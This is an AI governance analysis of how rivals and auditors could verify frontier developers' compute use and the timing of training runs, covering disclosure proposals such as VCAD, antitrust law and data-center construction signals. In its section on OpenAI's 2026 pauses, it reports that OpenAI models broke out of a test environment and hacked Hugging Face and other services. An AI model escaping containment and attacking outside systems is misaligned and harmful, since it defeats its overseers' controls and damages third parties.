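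The milestones do not include compute. The companies did not agree to report the size of their training runs, give advance notice of them or tell one another when they start. The controls must cover areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, but these areas have not been fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Training compute could in principle be added, though it would fit awkwardly in a list of dangerous capabilities.

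The auditors are the most promising part of the accord for an observer. By January every signatory should have an outside firm reviewing its controls, and some of these firms may see when large runs start. Their task under the accord is to judge whether the controls work, so they would need a wider contract and the company's permission to confirm anything about compute to a rival. The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

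### Publishing a breakdown of compute

The Institute for Progress wants AI companies to tell the public much more about how they are automating AI research. Among other things, it wants each company to report how it actually uses its compute, broken down into pretraining, RL on tasks with checkable answers, other post-training, research other than training, and serving customers. It also wants companies to explain how much each kind of work contributes to their models' progress. It thinks these disclosures should be voluntary, and that mandatory disclosure should concentrate on risk management, incidents, and the documents that describe how models should behave.

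Such a breakdown would address the main weakness of the EU's single total. Suppose Anthropic had published that pretraining took 10% of its computing in a quarter. With Epoch's range for Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 and the usual 40% utilization, that share would be between 2.6×10^26 and 5.3×10^26 FLOP. A rival would still not know whether this was one run or several. But a fall from 10% to 1% during a promised delay would be hard to reconcile with a large pretraining run.

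Commercial secrecy is the obvious objection. The Institute replies that leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts, and that the public interest outweighs the sensitivity of each company's own figures. It notes that OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-3 in 2020 and that Google published detailed results on scaling in 2022. The first argument applies better to general science than to a company's current plans. Rivals may understand how pretraining scales without knowing that a particular company has just doubled its spending on it, and disclosing that could reveal a product launch months ahead. The Institute accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the US government.

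A voluntary scheme also lets the least cooperative company opt out. If four developers published their breakdowns and a fifth refused, the fifth would see the other four without revealing its own. The Institute hopes that employees and industry groups can restore a habit of openness, but that habit formed when models earned little money and may not survive now that the companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year. An outside auditor would also have to check the figures.

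## Voluntary disclosure and how it can limit what rivals learn

A developer can publish figures about its computing without a law requiring it. The leading American companies already reveal a good deal about how much computing they have bought, often to impress investors, but very little about how they use it. A rival needs to know about use to confirm a promised delay. Under recent proposals, developers would disclose that information in regular, audited reports. It is hard to design a report that reassures competitors without revealing the company's plans.

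### What developers publish now

Developers that let anyone download their models tend to publish the most. In its December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining, which works out to 1,300 hours, or 54 days. It also disclosed that V3 uses 37 billion weights per token (P) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (D), so the formula C ≈ 6PD gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. An outsider can therefore work out the run's size and length, but not its start date, and only after the run has ended.

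Companies that keep their models private publish much less. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. OpenAI and Anthropic's system cards for new models mostly cover safety tests, and neither the GPT-5 card nor the Claude Opus 4 card, both from 2025, gives the training compute. These companies still seem to disclose little about training. When OpenAI released some pretraining results in November 2026, without any compute figures, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka called the release "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

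Anthropic revealed more in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts that amount and an estimated maximum of $640 million for free users. This leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The same calculation for a year earlier gives about 51%.

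A prospectus is better evidence than a blog post because securities law punishes false statements in it. But Anthropic runs its computing as one shared resource and did not break down the 66% any further, so the money could have paid for one large pretraining run or for thousands of experiments. The figures are also in dollars, not chip-hours, and Anthropic pays more per unit for computing it rents at short notice.

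### Capacity figures for investors

Epoch estimated Anthropic's chips from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts (GW), which comes from a memo that OpenAI sent its investors in April 2026, just after Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported on the memo. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, the memo put OpenAI's own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 GW. Its subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, and OpenAI said its capacity had grown from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024. Quartz (2026) points out that both companies were moving toward stock market listings. Anthropic promoted its own computing capacity in response, describing a new deal with Google and Broadcom as its largest compute commitment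 so far in a statement quoted by Tangermann.

The 1.9 GW figure could still be accurate. Epoch's separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending is close to it, and a company takes a legal risk if it lies to investors. But a figure in gigawatts is ambiguous unless the company defines it. If 1.9 GW were the total power of the sites, and their peak PUE were 1.4, the computing equipment would have slightly less than 1.4 GW.

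OpenAI's April memo forecast that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 GW in 2027, which soon looked too low. By October, *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, gave 5 GW for 2026, 9.5 GW for 2027 and more than 15 GW for 2028. Anthropic had signed several large contracts in the meantime, so the forecast may have been reasonable in April. These figures are all plans, and some of the capacity may arrive late.

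Announcements of future capacity deserve particular caution. "Lots of things have been announced and then canceled," says Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Binding contracts are more credible. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and about 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. But the commitments run for years. The Google contract lasts until 2033, so rivals can learn little from its value about how many chips Anthropic will have next spring.

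### OpenAI's pretraining scores

In November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct measure of its pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in material it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledged that the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

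OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that one model began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the scores. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

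Rivals learned a lot from OpenAI's chart. It included an unreleased internal model, so they now know that OpenAI had pretrained that model, at least in part, by late November. But they cannot work out how much compute it took, because scores also improve with better data and algorithms. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, without separating the two. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and who considers perplexity a better guide to pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

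Pachocki wants developers to agree on perplexity scores that they will not exceed until their safety methods improve. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models are not predicting the same units. Other companies also cannot test their models on OpenAI's private code. A more basic problem for checking a delay is that a developer can measure a model's score only after training it, so a new score cannot show that a run is about to start.

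### The VCAD proposal

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development, has proposed reports called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which would show how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) made the case for them on November 10 in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Dean and Larsen (2026) published a procedure a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

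A company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the chip type, the hours used, the period and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also record the code and datasets, and which AI agent started the job if a person didn't. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training. The log would omit transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to store their data.

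The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and publish the conversion ratios. A ratio that suits training may badly understate a chip's value for inference, as the earlier comparison of H20s and H100s showed. A company could change its reported shares considerably just by choosing a different ratio.

Next, AI systems and human reviewers would classify each job by its purpose. Capabilities work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Training runs, experiments with algorithms, data generation and the inference that supports them would all count. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define. They put idle chips in a separate category, which covers spares, broken chips and new racks not yet in use.

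Their example shows a company before and after it moves most of its capabilities work to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures in the first column are illustrative. But the 66% for capabilities, which includes customer use that feeds back into training, happens to match the minimum share for training, research and internal use in Anthropic's accounts.

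Dean and Larsen suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks, with an explanation of the method, any unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities work, 30 draws would miss all of it only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). This optimistically assumes that a reader could recognize a mislabeled project from the company's own description.

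A third-party auditor would verify the result. Lifland says the auditor must check that the visible chips do what the company claims and that the company has no other chips doing something else. He considers public reports desirable but not strictly necessary. If competitors trusted the auditor, it could publish almost nothing even with access to everything.

Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure would not be robust in a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to mislead the auditor. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. They base this figure on reasoning about a system that nobody has yet built, not on a trial with a company's records, so it is better read as a target than as a known error rate.

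An error of 6% would also matter a great deal if it meant 6% of a company's total compute. For Anthropic, which had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, that is about 71,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, they could perform 2.2×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, nearly six times the training compute of Llama 3 405B. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which introduces the proposal on the group's blog, discusses capping capabilities work at 15% of compute. With that error, a company that appeared to be exactly at the cap might be using 21%.

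They write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" and published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. Lifland rates his confidence as medium.

### Replies and objections

No laboratory appears to have officially answered the VCAD proposal. The closest response came from Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally than make them move compute away from research. His view may not be the company's, since he wrote in *evhub's Shortform* that finding Anthropic's possible safety mistakes is one of his team's core responsibilities.

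The AI Futures Project replied on November 24, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), that compute caps are about as good as delays on internal use, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has larger effects in the long run, so the best policy would combine them. Lifland had already argued that an auditor would also need VCAD to check a delay, to confirm that no internal job was running a forbidden model. The disagreement with Hubinger is therefore mainly about what to restrict, and companies could start keeping the logs before anyone settles it.

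Lifland argues that if an agreement only postponed training runs, researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and the company could use all those improvements at once when training resumed. A rival that confirmed a six-week delay would know that the run had not started, but the delay might not make the eventual model much worse.

Investors in smaller companies have a different worry about disclosure laws in general. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that penalties for inaccurate reports make compliance very expensive, and that a large company with thousands of lawyers can bear the cost more easily than a startup. This is a good reason to exempt startups from VCAD, but not much of a reason to exempt a company that spends more than a billion dollars a month on computing.

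A voluntary scheme would also favor any company that refused to join. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious laboratories. A company considering such reports therefore has good reason to ask how little it can disclose and still be believed.

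### Ways of publishing less

Too much disclosure can also change how companies do their research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. Its *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments because it would leak, which would make the experiments less useful. Companies can make compute reports less revealing in several ways, each with its own drawback.

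A company could report its compute use in bands, saying that pretraining took "10 to 25%" of its compute instead of 22%. California's law on AI training data offers a precedent. According to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, developers must publish a summary of their datasets but may give the number of data points in general ranges. Wide bands can hide large changes, but if a company moves up to the next band, even by a tiny amount, its rivals learn that it has just passed 25%.

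Delaying disclosure makes the figures less useful to a competitor planning next month's product launch, but also to one deciding whether to keep holding back.

**Rolling averages.** Each report could give the average of the last six two-week periods. A sudden increase of 30 percentage points would then appear as six increases of five points. But a patient rival could undo exact averages by subtraction. If *A* is the published average and *x* the true share in one period,

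$$6 \times (A_t - A_{t-1}) = x_t - x_{t-6}.$$

A rival that knew the share from six periods ago could calculate today's share from the difference between the last two averages. Rounding the averages to the nearest five points prevents this, because the result could then be wrong by as much as 30 points.

**Shares without totals.** Percentages alone do not reveal the size of the fleet, although a rival can multiply them by an outside estimate of the total, such as Epoch's. When a fleet is growing quickly, a falling percentage can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose Anthropic cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20% between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, while its total power grew from 1.4 to 5 GW, the growth Parekh reports. The power available for capabilities work would still rise slightly, from 0.92 to 1 GW. A cap on the share should therefore come with at least a range for the total.

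**Threshold statements.** A company or its auditor could also state only whether any training run exceeded a set amount of compute, as suggested earlier for cloud providers and governments. This reveals the least, but it works only if the threshold fits the promise being checked. A statement that no run exceeded 10^27 FLOP would not help a rival worried about runs half that size.

**Sealed commitments.** A company could publish a hash of its exact report every two weeks and reveal the reports a year later. Until then, rivals would learn nothing about its training from the hashes. As with the simultaneous disclosure described earlier, each hash must include a secret random number. Otherwise a rival could guess the report, because there are only about 4.6 million ways to divide 100% among five categories in whole numbers, and a laptop could try them all in seconds. The company should also leave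 the random numbers with an auditor, in case it later refuses to reveal an embarrassing report.

### An example: a three-month run on 30% of the fleet

Suppose a developer has one million H100e and normally uses 5% of them for small pretraining experiments. On February 8, 2027, it starts a run on another 30%, or 300,000 H100e. The run lasts 90 days, until May 8, and reaches 9.2×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization.

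VCAD's published categories might not reveal this run, because they count both experiments and training runs as capabilities work. If the developer took the chips from its own experiments, the capabilities figure would stay at 64%. The example therefore assumes that the developer reports pretraining separately, as the Institute for Progress recommends.

| Report | First sign | Age of the run | What a rival can conclude |
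|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share every two weeks, published a week later | February 21 | 13 days | A run has probably started; its date and share of the fleet are clear by March 7 |
| Quarterly band, published a month later | April 30 | 81 days | Pretraining has increased |
| Threshold statement for the quarter, six months later | September 30 | Over for nearly five months | At least one run passed the threshold |

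The exact reports reveal the run quickly. The report for February 1 to 14 puts pretraining at 20%, because the extra chips were in use for only half the period (5 + 30 × 7/14). The next report, on March 7, gives 35%. If the run's share of the fleet was constant, a rival can work out from the 20% that the run began halfway through the earlier period, on February 8. On March 7 the run is less than a third complete, and the rival has two months to prepare a response.

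The rival learns much less from quarterly bands of under 10%, 10 to 25%, 25 to 50% and over 50%. The run occupies 52 days of the first quarter, so pretraining averages 22% over the quarter. A much smaller run, using 10% of the fleet since January 1, would fall in the same band. The second quarter averages 18%, also in that band, so the rival cannot tell when the run ended. But if the same run had begun on January 1, the first quarter would have averaged 35%, in the next band up.

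Suppose the threshold statement uses an agreed size of 5×10^26 FLOP. The run passes that size on March 28, so the developer answers yes for the first quarter. A rival reads that answer on September 30, when the finished model may already be on sale.

Now suppose the developer has promised not to start a large run in February or March and keeps its word. The exact reports stay at 5%, and by February 21 a rival has good evidence that the developer kept its promise for the first two weeks. The quarterly band is "under 10%", which would still allow 100,000 H100e to train all quarter and reach 3×10^26 FLOP. The threshold statement reports that no run crossed the threshold, but it arrives six months after the promise expired. Until then, a rival that had held back in return would have had to rely on trust.

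The conflict is hard to avoid because rivals seeking reassurance want to know whether a large run has started, and the developer wants to keep that secret. But a developer that has publicly promised to wait loses little by confirming that it is waiting. While the promise lasted, an auditor could state every two weeks that no run above the agreed size was under way. For Anthropic's delay, each statement would only confirm what the company had already announced. The statements would have to end on a date set in advance, or the first missing one would reveal that the next run had started. After that date, the developer could return to quarterly bands and sealed reports.

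This arrangement suits a delay of fixed length better than an open-ended agreement under which each company could start a run whenever it met certain safety conditions. Under an open-ended agreement, the end of a company's statements would suggest to rivals that it was starting a run, and the companies would have to accept either that leak or a later warning.

### Antitrust law

Competition authorities worry when rivals exchange information about their capacity, because rivals can use this information to avoid competing. A company that knows its competitor has no spare chips can raise its prices without losing many customers. This is a realistic concern in AI, since OpenAI told its investors that compute limits what companies can sell. US law can treat such an exchange as evidence of a cartel, or as a violation in itself if it harms competition.

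From 1996 to 2023, under a policy statement for health care, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs if it met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to take part. No company could account for more than 25% of any published figure, and the results could not let readers identify individual companies' data. Lawyers in other industries also used the statement as a guide. The agencies have since withdrawn it, so meeting these conditions no longer offers the same protection.

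Even a combined total for the five developers in Epoch's table would have failed the test. They had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI had 28% and Google DeepMind 26%. An exact report every two weeks for each named company fails it more clearly. A company that publishes such reports on its own initiative faces less antitrust risk than one that exchanges them privately, because this part of antitrust law is about agreements between companies and everyone can read a public report. Lawyers would still ask whether the companies had agreed to publish together, and why.

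An agreement to slow down raises a larger antitrust problem than the reports do. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to restrict competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. AI companies would argue that their agreement protected the public, whereas the carmakers' agreements harmed it. A court might accept that, but few companies would want to risk losing the case. A government could reduce the risk by running the scheme itself or by granting a narrow exemption. Amodei wants this kind of help from government, while Gomez distrusts it.

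### Penalties for false reports

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their reports through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated law as soon as possible. SB 53's penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about half an hour of that spending. Investors who lost money because of a false financial report could sue for far more.

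Severe penalties would strengthen Perault's objection, because classifying jobs is uncertain and an honest company will make mistakes. The error estimate in each VCAD report would help protect such a company. If it reported 20% with an error of two percentage points, it could defend itself if the true figure were 21%, but not if it were 35%.

Someone would also have to prove that a report was false. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that interviews with legally protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute shares if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. Sealed reports would make that testimony more useful. An employee who left a company two years after a disputed run could compare the opened report with what they had seen, and the company could not claim to have reported something different at the time.

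## How early and how precisely each signal dates a run

Most signals that rivals can see today appear long before a run, while a data center is being built, or long after it, when the finished model is on sale. No developer publishes the exact reports, issued every two weeks, that would date a run to the day. Lead time is how long before a run starts the signal becomes visible, and timing resolution is how narrowly the signal can date an event. A land sale, for example, has an exact date, but the first run on that land may be three years away.

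### From land purchase to model release

The table lists the signals in roughly the order they appear. For a new site, lead time ends when its chips are first used, which is the earliest a training run could start there.

| Signal | Event it dates | Lead time | Timing resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Owner's commitment to a site | About 3 years | A day, once someone finds the deed |
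| Grid connection request | Request for power | Often years | A day for the request, years for the power |
| Air permit | Regulator's decision | Months, or none if the site opens first | A day |
| Land clearing | Start of construction | 8 to 16 months | Days |
| Finished roof | End of the outer structure | 5 to 8 months or more | Days |
| Chip sale | Delivery to the first buyer | About 3 months | A quarter |
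| Moving fans, waste heat | First operation of a building | None | Weeks to months |
| EU notification (confidential) | Developer learns that a model will pass the threshold | From a week before the run to a week after it starts | Up to two weeks |
| Provider's job records (confidential) | Start of a large job | None | About an hour |
| Fast power meter (needs access) | Training in progress | None | Minutes to a day |
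| Company announcement | Whatever the company chooses | Varies | A day at best |
| Financial filing | Spending over a period | None | A quarter or half-year |
| Model release | End of training | None | Months |

The figure for land comes from very few cases. Microsoft began developing its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2023, according to Baxtel, and its first data center there, Fairwater, was fully operational in June 2026. According to a less reliable source, WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*, Amazon chose the New Carlisle site in late 2022, also about three years before the first buildings were running.

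Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait of four years for power in the United States, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell. Companies avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. *OpenAI Stargate* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that at least three of the Stargate project's seven US sites will have gas plants for this reason. A site's place in the queue for grid power is therefore a poor guide to its opening date.

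Permits have precise dates but no fixed relation to the start of operations. In Memphis, xAI waited nearly six months for its turbine permit. At Colossus 2, the first chips began running around October 2025, before Mississippi issued the permit for the permanent turbines in March 2026. xAI had installed none of those turbines by mid-May, according to Cleanview.

Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the first work on a site to one gigawatt (GW) of total power. The low end was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which the company missed. Land clearing there began in late February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that IT power grew from 490 megawatts (MW) on April 6, 2026, to 946 MW on June 15. With cooling and other overheads, the site must have passed 1 GW of total power between those dates, after 13 to 15 months. Abilene took about 29 months, if its last two buildings opened in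 November 2026 as Epoch estimates.

A site has usable computing capacity well before it reaches a full gigawatt. The first cluster at Colossus 2 came about eight months after land clearing, and the first building at Abilene about 16 months after. Converting an existing building can be faster still. xAI set up Colossus 1 in a former factory in 122 days, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. Counting from the start of construction can also mislead when a site's purpose changes. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as an ordinary data center in 2017, and Meta turned it toward AI only in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

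Once a roof is complete, Epoch AI assumes another 150 days until operation, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The 150-day assumption was too short for Abilene's fourth building. Its roof was complete by September 26, 2025, so 150 days would have ended in late February 2026. Even Epoch's late May estimate, which was probably too early, puts the opening nearly eight months after the roof was complete.

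Epoch's other standard assumption, that chips are in use a quarter after they are sold, fits Abilene better. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and the site's developer, Crusoe, announced at the end of September that the first phase was live. This is only one case, and Epoch used the same three months to help date the building.

The timing of satellite images can limit the precision further. Free, low-resolution images are available about every three days in clear weather, so an analyst can usually date land clearing or a new roof to within a week or so. Sharper images come irregularly, and Epoch lists only five of them for Abilene, where work began in May 2024. The Federation of American Scientists says older images are easier to obtain than new ones. Satellite imagery is therefore better suited to reconstructing a site's history than to learning what happened there last week.

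### How long a run lasts

A signal that arrives a month after a run starts is useful only if the run lasts much longer than a month. Epoch AI found that the training runs of notable models have become about 1.2 times longer each year since 2010. In a later comment on the forum post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, Epoch put the growth over the past decade at around 30% a year. Epoch also said that recent large runs, such as Llama 3's, often took up to 90 days, and that simply extending the trend would give nine-month runs by the end of the decade.

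The trend will probably not continue for long. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that waits and starts with better ones can overtake a rival whose run has gone on too long. Epoch used this argument to estimate the maximum sensible length of a run. Developers also have commercial reasons to finish sooner.

Quarterly figures are more useful for detecting long runs than short ones. If a company publishes its figures a month after each quarter ends, a rival learns of a new run between 30 and 120 days after it starts. If runs are equally likely to start on any day of the quarter, a 90-day run would be over by then in a third of cases. A nine-month run would always be less than half complete.

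A model's release dates its training run much less precisely. According to Epoch AI, weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. If the run lasted 60 to 120 days and the gap was 30 to 120 days, the run started between 90 and 240 days before the release, a window of five months. A long stage of reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining would widen that window.

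### Capacity has a visible start, a run does not

Every signal in the table up to the chip sale shows when capacity is being built. Analysts can often use these signals to tell months in advance when a rival will be able to do a larger run. But a run on chips already working needs no new land, permit, roof or delivery. For example, Anthropic could start its next pretraining run on the chips already at New Carlisle, and the site would look much the same from above whether the run started in November or January.

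A cloud provider's records or an EU notification could help date the run, but both are confidential. The public signals that follow the chip sale either show only that a building is active or depend on the company's own statements.

Even at a new site, the first run may start well after the building opens. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes that a data center's chips become operational later than the data center itself. In September 2025 Colossus 2 had enough chillers for 200 MW, but Epoch dates its first working cluster to about six weeks later. The owner may then use the chips to serve customers for months before training anything large on them.

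### OpenAI's pauses as a test

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 give an unusual chance to ask what outsiders could have noticed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on August 18 that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, added that the company had restarted a large run on August 28. OpenAI paused training again later in September.

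The published accounts of the August pause rely on OpenAI's word. Neither of its posts includes power data or an outside auditor's confirmation, and Fortune's report is based on the company's statement. The government also seems to have relied on OpenAI for information about its new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay the release.

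The August pause would probably have been hard to confirm from outside signals anyway, because OpenAI kept doing so much other work, including smaller training runs and evaluations. It later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". OpenAI could also give the freed chips to customers or to safety work. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

The Abilene site could also have become hotter during a real pause, because Oracle was adding buildings. Four buildings with 412 MW of IT power were operating in late July, and Oracle had delivered two more by September 10. If the pause had idled a tenth of the chips in the first four, their power draw would have fallen by at most about 41 MW, while a single new building can add as much as 103 MW.

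OpenAI says it was waiting for new safety and security requirements before it restarted its large run. Because Oracle delivered the new buildings at around the time of the restart, an analyst could also have mistakenly concluded that OpenAI had been waiting for chips.

OpenAI's own statements don't fully date the events either. OpenAI did not say when the two-week pause began, so a reader can only place its start between the July incident and August 18. It disclosed the exact date of the restart, August 28, four days later. That is faster and more precise than any public signal in the table, but it depended entirely on OpenAI choosing to disclose it. It is also unclear whether the run first started on August 28, because OpenAI described it in August as a planned run on hold and in September as one that it had "restarted". An agreement that depends on start dates would have to specify whether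 the first start or a restart counts.

The September pause raises the same problem, because even a clear drop in heat could come from a fault or maintenance. A company that stopped nearly everything for several weeks might leave a visible drop at all its main sites, but someone would need images from before and during the pause to see it.

### Schedules that mislead

Announced dates are often wrong about when capacity becomes available. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (3DTested, 2026) reports that Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling at the site, too little for the advertised 550,000 chips even in winter. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May, which was about right, so Musk's announcement was three to five months early. SpaceX's stock market filing later described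 clusters that add up to at least 440,000 chips, still fewer than he had advertised.

A company may call a data center operational when only part of the planned campus is running. In September 2025, Microsoft planned to bring its Fairwater site in Wisconsin online in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* (2025). The following June, Microsoft (2026) announced that the site was "fully operational" and that construction had finished ahead of schedule, but it was describing only the first facility. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists 369 MW of IT power for July and 2,263 MW planned for 2028, so an analyst who took the announcement to cover the full plan would have overestimated the site's power about sixfold.

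Amazon used the same phrase for New Carlisle in October 2025, when seven of the site's 30 planned buildings had opened, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch warns that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computers first come online, so their dates are not directly comparable.

Careful outside observers also make mistakes. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Abilene had 0.6 GW in operation. Five days later, after Oracle posted about the site, Epoch cut its estimate to about 0.3 GW and moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

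The frequency of delays is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite-based estimates that some major projects will miss their deadlines by more than three months, which the companies deny. SemiAnalysis disputes the widely repeated claim that half of US data centers due in 2026 face delay or cancellation, arguing that the figure mostly reflects speculative projects on which construction hasn't started. That criticism seems fair, and it suggests treating sites that already have a roof and chillers, which may open a few months late, separately from sites that have only been announced, which may never open. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction.

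### What an observer has time to do

Land clearing usually happens a year or more before a site can host its largest runs, which gives rivals enough time to negotiate. Fairwater's planned growth to 2,263 MW, for example, leaves well over a year to agree on what Microsoft and its tenants may do with the added capacity. The negotiators would have to agree on limits for future runs, because nobody could yet say when one would start. They might have only four months if the developer converts an existing factory instead of clearing land.

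The three months between a chip sale and first use are enough time to arrange an inspection if the two sides already have an agreement and an auditor, but probably not enough to get both in place. The companies that signed the White House accord in September gave themselves until the end of December just to hire auditors. The warning may be even shorter than three months because chip makers publish their sales only after the quarter ends.

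An EU notification gives about a week's warning at best. An official allowed to act on it could ask the developer for an explanation or alert an auditor who already had access, but could not negotiate a new agreement in that time. An auditor who found a 90-day run two weeks after it started would still have about 11 weeks to object before it ended.

A rival that depends on financial filings and model releases can learn only afterwards whether a developer kept its promise to delay. It can then refuse to match the next delay, or ask for better evidence before matching it, but it cannot recover the time it lost by holding back. Anthropic's promised delay lasts until at least January 2027. To learn before then whether Anthropic has kept its promise, a rival would need an answer from an auditor or from Anthropic's cloud providers.

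## Runs spread across sites or mixed with other work

The evidence described so far works best for a large run that fills a new data center. An observer is much more likely to miss a run that shares its chips with other work, uses several sites at once, or takes place in a data center nobody has found. Compute-based evidence also becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute.

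### A run inside a busy fleet

A very large run can be a small part of what a developer does with its chips. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 computing budget, using figures from investor documents that journalists had seen. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research, which was one year's portion of a larger cost. Epoch assumed that OpenAI was spreading this cost over two years, which would put its 2024 spending on research computing at $2 billion.

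| Use of OpenAI's computing in 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
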